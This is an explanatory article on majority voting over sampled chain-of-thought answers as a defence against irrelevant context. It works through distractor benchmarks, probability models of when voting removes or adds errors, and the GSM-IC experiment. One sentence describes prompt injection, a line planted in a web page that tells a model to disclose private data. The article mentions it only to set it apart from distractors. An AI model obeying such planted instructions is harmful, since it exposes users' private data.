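# Majority voting over sampled answers as a defence against irrelevant input in language models

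## Irrelevant input and the voting procedure

Large language models answer questions less reliably when the prompt includes irrelevant text. One defence is majority voting, which means running the model several times on the same prompt and keeping the most common answer. Researchers at Google introduced the method in 2022 to raise accuracy on ordinary reasoning problems, and in 2023 a partly overlapping group tried it on problems with irrelevant text added.

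*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difficulty with a school problem. Jessica is six years older than Claire, Claire will be 20 in two years, and the problem asks how old Jessica is now. Claire is 18, so Jessica is 24. The researchers insert one sentence before the question, saying that twenty years ago Claire's father was three times as old as Jessica.

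The answer is still 24. If J, C and F are the present ages of Jessica, Claire and the father, the original problem gives C + 2 = 20 and J = C + 6, which are enough to find J. The extra sentence adds F − 20 = 3(J − 20), which introduces a new unknown and can only give the father's age, 32, once J is known. A model goes wrong if it tries to use the father's age to calculate Jessica's.

### What counts as irrelevant

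Irrelevant context is text in the prompt that neither changes the correct answer to the question nor helps a solver find it. A distractor is one piece of irrelevant context, such as the sentence about the father or a stray document. A distractor can share its subject matter with the rest of the prompt. The sentence about the father is irrelevant even though he belongs to the same family story as the girls.

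Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) use the word more narrowly in *The Intrusion Pathway*, only for statements that share no entity, relation or topic with the question. Their running example is the unfinished sentence "The capital of Germany is", and they measure how a preceding sentence changes the logit of "Berlin", the raw score from which the model computes that word's probability. A sentence that names Berlin as the capital raises the score by 4.8, and one that names Munich lowers it by 2.6. A remark that computers are useful lowers it by 1.1, and a longer remark about computers lowers it by 2.3. In this one example, the longer irrelevant remark lowered the score nearly as much as the false statement about the capital.

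The two are still different problems. The Munich sentence contains a rival answer, and a model that repeats it may be doing what its user wanted, if the user supplied the document as an authority. That justification doesn't apply when a remark about computers leads a model to a wrong answer. *When RAG Fails to Equalize* (2026), a study of factual questions about public companies, accordingly measures the effects of misleading and irrelevant context separately. Malicious instructions, such as a line planted in a web page that tells the model to disclose private data, are a third problem because they exploit the model's training to follow instructions. A distractor contains no instruction and need not come from anyone with bad intent.

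Prompt length is harder to separate out because every distractor also makes the prompt longer. One approach is to hold the amount of added text fixed and vary its content. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) reports a retrieval test that does this, with up to 100 distracting sentences around the one containing the required number. Accuracy stayed at 100% when the distractors gave a number under a different label, but fell to between 0% and 7% when they copied the wording of the true sentence and changed only the number. The number of added sentences therefore cannot explain the failures. However, the test had only 15 trials per condition, and the near-copies are closer to false information than to irrelevant text. Accuracy was 67% with one near-copy and 33% with two, compared with the 50% and 33% expected from choosing at random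 among the matching sentences.

### The accuracy drop in recent models

The harm is usually measured by the accuracy drop, which is accuracy on the clean problems minus accuracy on the same problems with distractors added. Shi and colleagues measured it on OpenAI models of the GPT-3 family. Newer models still lose accuracy, although the size of the drop depends a good deal on the kind of text added and the method of scoring.

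The broadest recent test is NoisyBench, which Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, assembled from eleven existing datasets. Three involve answering questions from retrieved documents, three involve reasoning (contest mathematics among them), three probe what the researchers call alignment, including social bias, and two involve the use of tools. Each of the 2,766 questions appears in four settings:

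- with no distractor;
- with random documents, for which the researchers drew 100 from a long-context test suite;
- with random chat histories, for which they drew 20 from a collection of real chatbot conversations;
- with a "hard negative", a passage that looks useful for the question and is not.

The document datasets already included hard negatives. Gemini-2.5-Pro, one of the models tested, wrote them for the reasoning and alignment datasets. The researchers then filtered out passages that changed the correct answer or gave it away.

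Average scores fell in every distractor setting for all seven models:

| Model | No distractor | Random documents | Random chats | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 70.6 | 65.2 | 56.9 | 45.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 58.8 | 49.9 | 49.3 | 35.0 |
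| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 58.4 | 45.2 | 46.5 | 32.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

These averages exaggerate the falls. Lee and colleagues use the harmonic mean, which is eleven divided by the sum of the reciprocals of the eleven scores, so the lowest scores affect it most. The last model in the table scored 0.8 on one tool-use dataset with hard negatives, and the reciprocal of that score makes up over 70% of the sum. The paper's headline drop of up to 80% comes from this result. On an ordinary mean of the same scores, the model falls from 48.5 to 26.8, or 45%. For Gemini-2.5-Pro the ordinary means are 80.2, 74.2, 67.3 and 57.0, so its falls are smaller but in the same order.

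Most of the underlying scores also do not measure the accuracy of a single answer. For nine of the datasets, Lee and colleagues report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If c of n samples are correct, the estimate for one question is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) counts the ways of choosing k samples from n. They set k to 8 wherever the original benchmark did not specify a value. For the tool-use datasets, they report the chance that all k attempts succeed, which is much stricter. A fall in pass@8 means that all eight answers are wrong more often, and in those cases a vote over them cannot return a correct answer.

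The averages also hide large differences between tasks. With hard negatives, Gemini-2.5-Pro fell from 87.7 to 83.2 on contest mathematics but from 84.0 to 33.0 on one of the document datasets. Lee and colleagues attribute the model's fall from 94.0 to 60.5 on the social-bias questions to random text, but in their table 60.5 is the score with hard negatives. With random documents, the score fell only to 90.0.

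In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) built an exam of sixty graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with one verified answer, and paired every problem with a version containing a red herring, an irrelevant passage that seems to belong to the problem. The median passage was 37 words long. Thirty-eight models answered each version five times with a request for an explanation and five times without, which produced 45,402 scored responses. The models were right 58.7% of the time on the clean problems. The red herring lowered the probability of a correct answer by 12.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.7.

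Thirty-seven of the thirty-eight models did worse with the red herring, and the worst affected lost 27.3 points. On the 7,434 responses that a fixed rule graded, the loss was larger than it was overall, at 21 points, which eases any doubts about having another language model grade most of the answers. Akimitsu keeps the problems private to prevent models from training on them, so outsiders must request them to check that the passages are irrelevant.

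Akimitsu found no sign that reasoning protects models from irrelevant passages, even though reasoning models write out a long chain of steps before they answer and so have more opportunity to notice that a passage is useless. Scores fell from 66.5% to 55.1% for models that reason by default, from 54.9% to 42.1% for models that can reason but do not by default, and from 44.3% to 30.4% for models with no reasoning mode. The three losses do not differ detectably (p = 0.67), but the last group had only five models, so the comparison could have missed a modest protective effect.

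Reasoning did affect how the answers varied over the five repeats. With the red herring added, models that reason by default changed their answer between repeats slightly more often than on the clean version. Models with no reasoning mode changed theirs slightly less often, even though they got more problems wrong. This matters for voting because a vote will return a wrong answer that recurs from run to run.

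There is little evidence on newer models. *GraphNIAH* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over graphs in very long prompts, includes GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.8-Flash. As the context grew from 200,000 to 922,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), Gemini-3.8-Flash's accuracy fell from 71% to 60% and GPT-5.6-Luna's stayed between 38% and 44%. Neither change was statistically significant, and the type of distractor made no clear difference. These results compare different amounts and kinds of distracting text, not prompts with and without it, so they don't show how much accuracy drops when distracting text is added.

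*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a new base model (one without the later training that turns a model into an assistant), compares scores on factual questions asked once without documents and once with documents that did not contain the answer. The documents cut scores by 30–40% in relative terms. Training on questions with irrelevant context reduced the loss to 10%, so training can remove much of the weakness, at least on a test that resembles the training.

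### Greedy decoding, temperature and chains of thought

Voting works only if repeated runs can produce different answers. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so repeated runs on the same prompt give nearly the same answer. Sampling draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If token i has logit z_i and the temperature is T, its probability is proportional to exp(z_i/T). When the logits of two tokens differ by 1, the likelier token is 2.7 times as probable as the other at a temperature of 1, and 7.4 times as probable at 0.5. As T approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding.

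A temperature of zero does not guarantee identical answers. Akimitsu set the temperature to zero for every request and found in pilot runs that DeepSeek R1 still changed its final answer across repeats on about one question in five. According to R1's documentation, the setting has no effect, and OpenAI's GPT-5 family does not support it. Greedy decoding is therefore not really available as a baseline for such models, and the natural comparison for a vote is a single sample.

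Small differences in wording matter most when the model reasons in steps. In chain-of-thought reasoning, the model writes intermediate steps before its final answer, such as "Claire is 18 now, Jessica is six years older, so Jessica is 24." An early token can determine which quantity the model computes first, and two chains that differ at that point may reach different answers, or the same answer through different steps.

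### The voting procedure

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, turned this variation to use. They named the method self-consistency, and it is the same procedure as majority voting over sampled chains of thought:

1. Fix the prompt. Every run receives the same text, distractors included.
2. Sample N chains of thought independently, at a temperature above zero. Wang and colleagues used 0.5 or 0.7, depending on the model, and drew 40 chains per question in their main experiments.
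3. Extract the final answer from each chain and set the reasoning aside. Their prompts led the model to close with the words "The answer is", and for arithmetic a parser took the first number after that phrase.
4. Normalise the answers, so that "24", "24.0" and "24 years old" count as one.
5. Count how many chains gave each answer.
6. Return the answer with the highest count, and settle ties by a rule chosen beforehand.

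The procedure returns the answer a that maximises Σ 1(a_i = a), where a_i is the final answer of chain i and the indicator 1(·) equals one when the two match. If answers tie, an implementer can take the one that appeared first, choose at random or draw more samples. The implementer also has to decide how to treat a chain that breaks off before it reaches an answer. The simplest option is not to count it.

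Suppose ten chains on the altered age problem give 24 four times, 26 three times, 12 twice and 32 once. Of the wrong answers, 26 is Jessica's age in two years, 12 is the father's age twenty years ago and 32 is his age today. The vote returns 24 with only 40% of the chains behind it, because majority voting picks the most common answer even if it falls short of a majority. If two of the four correct chains wrote "twenty-four" and careless normalisation left that as a separate answer, 26 would win by three votes to two.

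Wang and colleagues reasoned that a hard problem usually has several correct routes to its one answer, while mistakes tend to scatter over many different answers. Voting adds up the support from all the sampled routes that lead to each answer. Greedy decoding follows a single route, which may not end at the answer that most sampled routes would reach. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B model from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4%. Those problems contained no distractors. A distractor might lead many routes to the same mistake, which would break the assumption that mistakes scatter.

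The procedure also needs answers that a program can compare. Wang and colleagues limit it to problems whose final answer comes from a fixed set, such as numbers or multiple-choice options. Two good summaries of the same report will almost never match word for word, so counting exact matches would give each one vote. Wang and colleagues suggest that voting could extend to open-ended text with a good test of whether two outputs agree, but such a test introduces its own errors.

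### Accuracy and stability

Robustness to irrelevant text can mean accuracy, which is giving the right answer despite the distractor, or stability, which is giving the same answer with and without it. A model that answers 26 to both versions of the age problem is stable but wrong both times. In Akimitsu's exam, the red herring changed Claude Sonnet 4's score by 0.2 of a point, less than any other model's, but Claude's overall accuracy was only about average for the group.

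Akimitsu takes the unchanged accuracy as a sign that the model's answers barely change, but losses on some questions can cancel gains on others. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) measured the overall change in accuracy separately from the changes on individual questions. They put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of benchmark questions and sampled 20 answers to each question with this text and 20 without it, with the models' reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. For each question, they calculated the change in the share of correct answers. The average of these changes gives the effect on accuracy. They call the average of the absolute changes instability, and they corrected it for the random variation expected from repeated sampling.

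GPT-5.5's accuracy moved by no more than 0.9 points on any of four benchmarks, while its instability reached 4.9 points. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, GPT-5.4 lost 2.1 points on average, but 26.2 points on the tenth of questions where its accuracy fell most. One small Gemini model gained 8.5 points on a set of graduate-level science questions after the gibberish. The affected questions differed from model to model, with an average correlation of zero on MMLU-Pro, so nobody could have identified them by reading them. By contrast, the distraction rate in *When RAG Fails to Equalize* counts only answers that turn from right to wrong, so a model with equal gains and losses looks worse on that measure than on accuracy.

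The near-zero averages for GPT-5.5 seem to conflict with the 12-point loss in the economics exam. The most likely reason for the difference is that Akimitsu's passages look like part of the problem, while made-up words resemble nothing in the question, and Lee and colleagues found that accuracy declines as a distractor becomes more similar to the question. This explanation is an inference, because the studies also differ in their models and tasks.

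Voting can make answers more stable without making them more accurate. If a distractor lowers the share of correct samples from 90% to 70%, the most common answer is still the correct one, so the voted answer doesn't reflect the drop. The voted answer also stays the same if one wrong answer is the most common both with and without the distractor, and voting then returns that wrong answer more consistently than a single sample would.

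## When a majority vote removes errors and when it adds them

A simple probability model shows which errors a vote can remove. With fixed sampling settings, a language model given prompt x produces each possible final answer a with some probability p(a | x). This is the sum of the probabilities of all the chains of thought that end in a. On the problem about Jessica's age, a model might give the correct answer, 24, with probability 0.9 and various wrong answers with a total probability of 0.1.

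A distractor changes the prompt, so the model draws its answers from a different distribution. Suppose that the sentence about Claire's father lowers the probability of the correct answer, 24, to 0.4 and gives 26, 12 and 32 probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. These numbers are invented, like those in the other worked examples below. A vote only takes more samples from this altered distribution, not from the one that the clean prompt would have produced.

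### Convergence on the most probable answer

By the law of large numbers, the share of samples that give an answer approaches that answer's probability as N grows. On the altered age problem, the share for 24 approaches 40% and the share for 26 approaches 30%, so 24 almost certainly leads once N is large enough.

Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, prove the general result that the vote converges on the most probable answer as samples are added, provided that no other answer is equally probable. For each rival answer, they subtract the votes for the most probable answer from the votes for the rival. Each new sample lowers this difference on average, so the chance that the rival is ahead shrinks towards zero. With a finite number of rivals, the chance that any of them is ahead also shrinks towards zero.

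List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, proved the same result for people voting on several options, even when each voter picks the correct option with a probability well below one half. One of their calculations uses the same four probabilities as the age example. The correct option is the sole winner with probability 0.512 among 11 voters, 0.770 among 51, 0.873 among 101 and 0.980 among 301.

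According to *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025), the number of samples a majority vote needs to settle on the most probable answer grows with one over the square of the gap in probability between the top two answers. With two answers at 0.6 and 0.4, about 65 samples give the likelier one a 95% chance of winning. At 0.51 and 0.49, the gap is a tenth as large, and reaching the same 95% chance takes about 6,800 samples.

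Voting removes sampling noise, the chance that a particular sample differs from the model's most probable answer. It cannot help if that answer is wrong. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) expresses this distinction as a margin, the probability of the correct answer minus that of the most probable wrong answer. If the margin is positive, the vote's error rate falls exponentially with the number of samples, but if it is negative, more samples make the vote return the wrong answer more consistently.

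Statistical guarantees about a vote can establish which answer is most probable, but not whether it is correct. *CITE* (2026) makes this distinction for its test, which lets a user stop sampling once the evidence shows that a chosen answer is the model's single most probable one. General accounts of majority voting sometimes omit the condition that the correct answer must be the most common one for extra samples to help. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists as a key property that "Accuracy improves monotonically with N", the number of samples, although its explanation covers only cases that meet this condition.

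### Two possible answers

The effect of N is easiest to calculate when there are only two possible answers and N is odd, which rules out ties. If each sample is correct with probability p, the vote is correct whenever more than half of the samples are:

P(N) = Σ C(N, k) p^k (1 − p)^(N−k), summed over k from (N + 1)/2 to N.

Each term is the probability of exactly k correct samples. For p = 0.6 and N = 3, the vote wins with two or three correct samples:

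- two correct: 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432
- three correct: 0.6³ = 0.216

If each sample is independently correct with probability 0.6, majority voting raises accuracy from 0.6 with one sample to 0.648 with three, 0.683 with five and about 0.83 with 21. If that probability is 0.4, accuracy falls from 0.4 to 0.352 with three samples, 0.317 with five and about 0.17 with 21.

Adding two more samples shows why the direction depends on p. They can change the result only if the first N votes split as evenly as an odd number allows. A wrong majority of one flips if both new samples are correct, and a correct majority of one flips if both are wrong. The net change in accuracy is

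P(N + 2) − P(N) = (2p − 1) × C(N, (N + 1)/2) × [p(1 − p)]^((N + 1)/2).

All the factors after the first are positive, so each added pair of sampled answers raises accuracy if p is above 0.5 and lowers it if p is below 0.5.

### The spread of the wrong answers

With more than two possible answers, p alone no longer determines whether a majority vote removes or adds errors. For p = 0.4 and N = 3 again, the result can differ between a prompt on which every error is the same wrong answer and one on which the errors are spread over different wrong answers.

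If a single rival has the whole of the remaining 0.6, the correct answer needs at least two of the three votes:

- three correct: 0.4³ = 0.064
- two correct: 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 0.288

The vote is right with probability 0.352, which is worse than a single sample.

Now let six rivals have a probability of 0.1 each. The two cases above still occur with the same probabilities and still produce a correct vote. In addition, the correct answer can survive with only one vote if the two wrong samples disagree:

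- The three samples can contain exactly one correct answer in three positions, which gives a factor of 3 × 0.4.
- The first wrong sample has probability 0.6. The second must give one of the other five wrong answers, which has probability 0.5.
- The probability of a three-way tie is therefore 3 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.36.
- A random choice among the tied answers is correct a third of the time, which adds 0.12.

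The total is 0.064 + 0.288 + 0.12 = 0.472. The vote is always wrong when two matching wrong samples outvote one correct sample (probability 0.072) or when no sample is correct (0.216). Breaking ties by taking the first answer would give the same total, because the correct sample is equally likely to be first, second or third.

The difference in the vote's accuracy between scattered and identical errors grows with more samples. With five samples, each with a 0.4 probability of being right, the vote is right with probability 0.596 if the errors are spread over several wrong answers and 0.317 if they are all the same wrong answer.

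A record of which samples were right or wrong is not enough to calculate how accurate a majority vote would have been. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) makes this point about stored model outputs and derives the range of voting accuracies that an incomplete record allows. On SuperGPQA, a multiple-choice benchmark, adding to the record the answer options and the number of samples without an answer narrowed that range by more than half. If the log includes how many samples gave each answer, an evaluator can calculate the average accuracy of votes of any size drawn from the stored samples, without simulation.

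### Three distractors compared

Suppose that a model answers a clean problem correctly with probability 0.9 and otherwise gives one particular wrong answer. Three different distractors could affect it as follows:

| Prompt | Probability of the correct answer and its rivals | N = 1 | N = 3 | N = 5 | N = 21 | N without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.9 against 0.1 | 0.900 | 0.972 | 0.991 | above 0.999 | 1 |
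| Mild distractor | 0.6 against 0.4 | 0.600 | 0.648 | 0.683 | 0.83 | 1 |
| Distractor that scatters errors | 0.4 against six rivals at 0.1 | 0.400 | 0.472 | 0.596 | 0.93 | 1 |
| Distractor with one attractive wrong answer | 0.4 against 0.6 | 0.400 | 0.352 | 0.317 | 0.17 | 0 |

With enough samples, voting corrects the errors caused by the mild distractor and by the one that scatters errors, because the correct answer is still the most probable. The scattering distractor does more harm to a single sample, but voting corrects its errors faster because the gap between the correct answer and each wrong one is larger. The correct answer has probability 0.4 and each of six wrong answers has 0.1, whereas under the mild distractor the correct answer has 0.6 and one wrong answer has 0.4. With the attractive wrong answer, each added pair of samples makes the vote less accurate.

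The accuracy drop can be misleading when N is small. With the mild distractor, going from one sample to three raises accuracy on the altered problem by almost five points, but the drop grows from 30 points to 32.4 because accuracy on the clean problem rises more. With 21 samples, the drop is about 17 points. Comparisons of voting with single samples should therefore report accuracy on the altered problems as well as the drop.

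A distractor that leads to one specific miscalculation seems more likely to make many samples agree on a wrong answer than one that causes slips at different points in the reasoning. The model of voting cannot establish how often either happens, so this has to be measured on real language models. For example, Althoubi (2026) found in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* that two wrong answers were more likely to match when a model's reasoning mode was switched on.

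### Recall at N

Recall at N, the share of problems for which at least one of N sampled answers is correct, is the same measure as the pass@k score in NoisyBench. If each sample for a problem is correct with probability p, all N are wrong with probability (1 − p)^N, so at least one is correct with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. Recall at N is the average of this probability over the problems.

If each sample has a probability p = 0.4 of being correct, the chance that at least one is correct is 0.784 for three samples, 0.922 for five and above 0.9999 for 21. For a given number of samples, this chance depends only on p, so it is the same whether the wrong answers agree or differ. If the wrong answers are all the same, with a probability of 0.6, a majority vote over 21 samples returns that wrong answer about 83% of the time, even though the correct answer almost certainly appears among the samples.

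Recall counts a problem as solved if at least one sampled answer is correct, so it rises towards 100% with more samples as long as every problem has some chance of a correct one. A majority vote is correct only if the correct answer is the most frequent. Voting accuracy can therefore be much lower than recall, even when recall is as high as the 99.7% that Shi and colleagues measured in their 2023 experiment.

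Voting accuracy still cannot exceed recall, and the gap between them is the most that a better way of choosing among the same samples could gain. However, guessing can inflate that gap. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that picks at random has a 99.8% chance of producing the correct option at least once in 21 samples, so high recall on such a test is weak evidence that the model can solve the problems.

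### Independence and Condorcet's jury theorem

The calculations so far assume that samples are independent given the prompt. Formally, the probability of a particular sequence of answers is a product:

P(a_1, …, a_N | x) = p(a_1 | x) × p(a_2 | x) × … × p(a_N | x).

Here x is the whole prompt, including the distractor. Once x is fixed, the sampled answers are independent, because the model generates each chain of reasoning separately. But all the chains start from the same prompt, so errors caused by the distractor can recur in all of them.

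Across a set of problems, the answers are correlated. Suppose that on half of the problems a sample is correct with probability 0.9 and on the other half with probability 0.4. Overall, a sample is wrong 35% of the time. If the first sample on a randomly chosen problem is wrong, the problem probably comes from the harder half, and the chance that a second sample is also wrong rises to 53%.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested whether independent draws can account for how much samples agree when the vote picks a wrong answer. For each question, they used other batches of samples from the same model to estimate how often it gives each answer. They then simulated votes by drawing answers independently at these estimated rates, and compared the agreement with that in the real votes. For five open-weight models on two benchmarks,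 with 32 samples per vote, the simulation reproduced essentially all of the agreement.

For OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the independence assumption reproduced 81–93% on graduate-level multiple-choice questions but only 59–78% on contest mathematics. Shifts in the model's preferences between batches could explain the remainder, and a simulation that allowed for such shifts more than accounted for it. The GPT-4.1 data came from a different collection process that did not record the temperature, so either the model or the process could have caused the difference from the open-weight models. For the open-weight models, at least, independence given the prompt is a good approximation.

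The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, applied the same binomial reasoning to juries in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* gives the modern statement. If jurors choose between two alternatives, judge independently, and are each correct with the same probability above one half, then the probability of a correct majority increases with the (odd) number of jurors and converges to one. Samples from one model on one prompt are all equally likely to be correct, since they come from the same distribution. A distractor can break the requirement that each sample be right more often than not or, with several possible answers, that the correct answer be the most probable.

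Real jurors face a similar difficulty because they all see the same evidence. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, assume that votes are independent given the evidence, which is a weaker assumption than independence given the defendant's actual guilt or innocence. If the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, every juror sees the same misleading evidence, and adding jurors doesn't correct it. As the jury grows, the probability of a correct verdict converges to the probability that the evidence isn't misleading, so even a unanimous jury of ten million may leave reasonable doubt.

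The prompt corresponds only partly to the evidence in Dietrich and List's jury model. They call evidence misleading if it would mislead an ideal observer, but a distractor would not mislead one because it leaves the correct answer unchanged. They also assume that each juror, more often than not, interprets any body of evidence as the ideal observer would, and a harmful distractor violates this assumption.

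The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a later theorem that fits distractors better, because it allows for conditions under which jurors are usually wrong. Those conditions include noise and heat, which are irrelevant to the question but impair everyone's judgment. For very large groups, the probability of a correct majority equals the probability that conditions favour correct judgments, plus half the probability that they are neutral. So for a set of prompts with two possible answers each, voting accuracy approaches the share of prompts on which the correct answer is still more probable, plus half the share on which the two answers are equally probable.

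### Accuracy that rises and then falls

On any one two-answer question, accuracy moves steadily in one direction as N grows. Over a set of questions it can rise and then fall. Suppose that a model answers every question in a clean test correctly with probability 0.9. Distractors have no effect on half of the questions, and on the other half they lower the probability to 0.4 against a single wrong answer. Accuracy over the whole altered set is then:

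| Samples | Unaffected half | Affected half | Whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.400 | 0.650 |
| 3 | 0.972 | 0.352 | 0.662 |
| 5 | 0.991 | 0.317 | 0.654 |
| 21 | above 0.999 | 0.17 | 0.59 |
| without limit | 1 | 0 | 0.500 |

Going from one sample to three raises accuracy by 7.2 points on the unaffected half and lowers it by 4.8 on the affected half. The next two samples add only 1.9 points on the unaffected half and lower accuracy by another 3.5 on the affected half. As more samples are added, accuracy soon nears its maximum on the unaffected half but keeps falling on the affected half.

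Chen and colleagues call a question easy if the correct answer is the most probable and difficult if a wrong answer is. Let α be the share of easy questions, p₁ the chance of a correct sample on them and p₂ the chance on difficult ones. For two possible answers, accuracy peaks near

N = 2 × ln[(α/(1 − α)) × (2p₁ − 1)/(1 − 2p₂)] / ln[p₂(1 − p₂)/(p₁(1 − p₁))],

provided that p₁ is further from 0.5 than p₂ is and that the first added pair of samples brings a net gain. In the example the formula gives 2.8, so three samples are best. The theorem that Chen and colleagues print for such mixtures predicts a steady rise here instead. Their proof reverses an inequality, and both direct calculation and the paper's own formula for the change from N to N + 2 give a rise followed by a fall. The opposite pattern also occurs. With easy questions at 0.65 and difficult ones at 0.1, their simulations show accuracy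 falling first and then recovering, because the difficult questions have little left to lose.

The researchers also observed the effect with GPT-3.5 on four sets of multiple-choice questions, averaging each result over 1,000 runs. On AVERITEC, a set of 500 claims with four possible verdicts, accuracy rose and then fell as the number of samples increased from 2 to 1,000. The model gave the correct verdict on one easy claim 67% of the time, so voting settled on it. On a difficult claim, it gave the correct verdict 34% of the time and a particular wrong one 56% of the time, so a vote over enough samples was always wrong.

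In conference slides on the same work, Chen and colleagues classed 53% of a set of high-school physics questions as easy and 47% as difficult. By their definition, unlimited voting would score 53% on that set. These tests added no distractors and used a model that is now several generations old, so the percentages are weak evidence about irrelevant text or current models. The arithmetic behind the rise and fall applies to any model that finds some questions easy and others difficult.

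Irrelevant text makes it hard to choose N in practice. In the example with half of the questions affected, a developer who tuned N on the clean test would see accuracy improve with every increase and might settle on 21 samples. On the altered test, 21 samples score 0.59, six points below a single sample. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* describes a related problem with calibration sets in which the correct answer is usually the most probable. On such a set, larger votes can look uniformly better even though they make the wrong answer more certain on a minority of questions.

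## The grade-school maths experiment that tested voting against irrelevant sentences

The probability model does not show how often a real distractor makes a wrong answer the most probable one. Shi and colleagues ran the largest direct test in 2023, on OpenAI models that are now several generations old. They added one irrelevant sentence to school maths problems and compared the accuracy of a single answer with that of a majority vote over 20 sampled answers. Voting raised accuracy with every prompt they tried it with, but for more than half of the problems, at least one choice of added sentence still made the majority answer wrong.

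### The altered problems

The test set is Grade-School Math with Irrelevant Context (GSM-IC). Its problems come from GSM8K, which Wang and colleagues also used to test voting on clean problems. Shi and colleagues drew 1,000 problems at random from the GSM8K training set and chose 100 that at least one of their prompting methods could solve. Sixty of these take two reasoning steps, and the other forty take three to seven.

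The researchers wrote sentence templates for each problem, most of them with blanks for a person and a number. In one problem, Jeanne needs tickets for fairground rides. One of its templates has somebody ride a number of kilometres to the bus station every day, and another gives somebody's shoe size. The templates and their fillers vary in three ways:

- **Topic.** Four templates stay close to the subject of the problem and four do not.
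- **Names.** Five fillers include a name from the problem, such as "Jeanne's neighbor", and five are unconnected names, such as "Ada".
- **Numbers.** Four numbers are within a factor of ten of some number in the problem or its solution, and four are outside that range.

Combining every template, name and number (eight templates, ten names and eight numbers) would give 640 versions of each problem, or 64,000 in all. GSM-IC has 58,052, presumably because some templates have no blank for a name or no blank for a number. The researchers checked by hand that the added sentences were acceptable English and did not change the answers. Where an added sentence made the question ambiguous, they reworded the question. For example, a problem about Kim's cherry saplings asks how many "she" has left, so they changed "she" to "Kim" when they added a sentence about Kim's mother.

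The experiments used a random sample of 4,000 versions to limit the cost. The sample covers all 100 original problems.

### Prompts, votes and measures

Shi and colleagues tested voting on code-davinci-002, a model from OpenAI's Codex line, with four kinds of prompt:

- **Chain of thought** shows the model one worked example with its intermediate steps.
- **Zero-shot chain of thought** gives no example and only adds "Let's think step by step".
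- **Least-to-most** shows an example that splits the problem into smaller questions and answers them in order.
- **Program** shows an example solution written in Python. The model writes a program for the new problem, and an ordinary Python interpreter runs it to get the answer.

The worked example, in which two girls count their apples, contained no distractor in any of the voting runs. The baseline was one answer from greedy decoding. For the vote, the researchers sampled 20 answers at a temperature of 0.7 and broke ties at random.

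They scored the results in two ways. Micro accuracy is the share of the 4,000 altered problems that a method answers correctly. Macro accuracy is the share of the 100 original problems that it answers correctly in every sampled version. Let P be the set of altered problems, B the set of original problems and P(b) the versions of problem b. If M(p) is the method's answer to version p and s(p) is the correct answer, then

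micro accuracy = (1/|P|) × Σ 1[M(p) = s(p)], summed over all p in P;

macro accuracy = (1/|B|) × Σ Π 1[M(p) = s(p)], with the product over all p in P(b) and the sum over all b in B.

Macro accuracy counts a problem as solved only if every version of it is answered correctly. A method that solves 39 of a problem's 40 versions therefore scores 97.5% on that problem in micro accuracy and zero in macro accuracy. Macro accuracy also depends on the number of versions sampled, since each extra version is another chance to fail.

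Normalised accuracy is either score divided by the method's accuracy on the 100 clean problems. With greedy decoding, the chain-of-thought prompt solved 95% of the clean problems and 72.4% of the altered ones, so its normalised micro accuracy is 76.2%.

The paper prints some of the model's answers, including those to the problem about Jessica's age. With each of three prompts, the model answered the clean version correctly, with 24, but gave a different wrong answer to the altered one. With the chain-of-thought prompt, it took 20 as Claire's present age and subtracted six to get 14. With the program prompt, it correctly worked out that Claire is 18 but also subtracted six, which gave 12. Only with the least-to-most prompt did it use the father's age to find Jessica's, and after a long string of faulty algebra it gave her age as 2.

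On another problem, the same three prompts all led to the same mistake. Lucy has $65 in the bank, deposits $15 and withdraws $4, and the added sentence gives her mother's monthly rent as $10. All three answers subtracted the rent, giving $66 instead of $76. These are single answers from different prompts, so they don't show how 20 samples from one prompt would split between different answers.

### Accuracy with and without voting

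Voting raised accuracy on the altered problems by between 15.7 and 35.3 percentage points (the paper's text speaks of more than 11 points, which understates its own table). The accuracy drops below follow from the scores on the clean and altered problems:

| Prompt | Clean, greedy | Clean, vote | Altered, greedy | Altered, vote | Drop, greedy | Drop, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 95.0 | 96.0 | 72.4 | 88.1 | 22.6 | 7.9 |
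| Least-to-most | 94.0 | 99.0 | 77.5 | 93.4 | 16.5 | 5.6 |
| Program | 83.0 | 91.0 | 54.4 | 74.6 | 28.6 | 16.4 |
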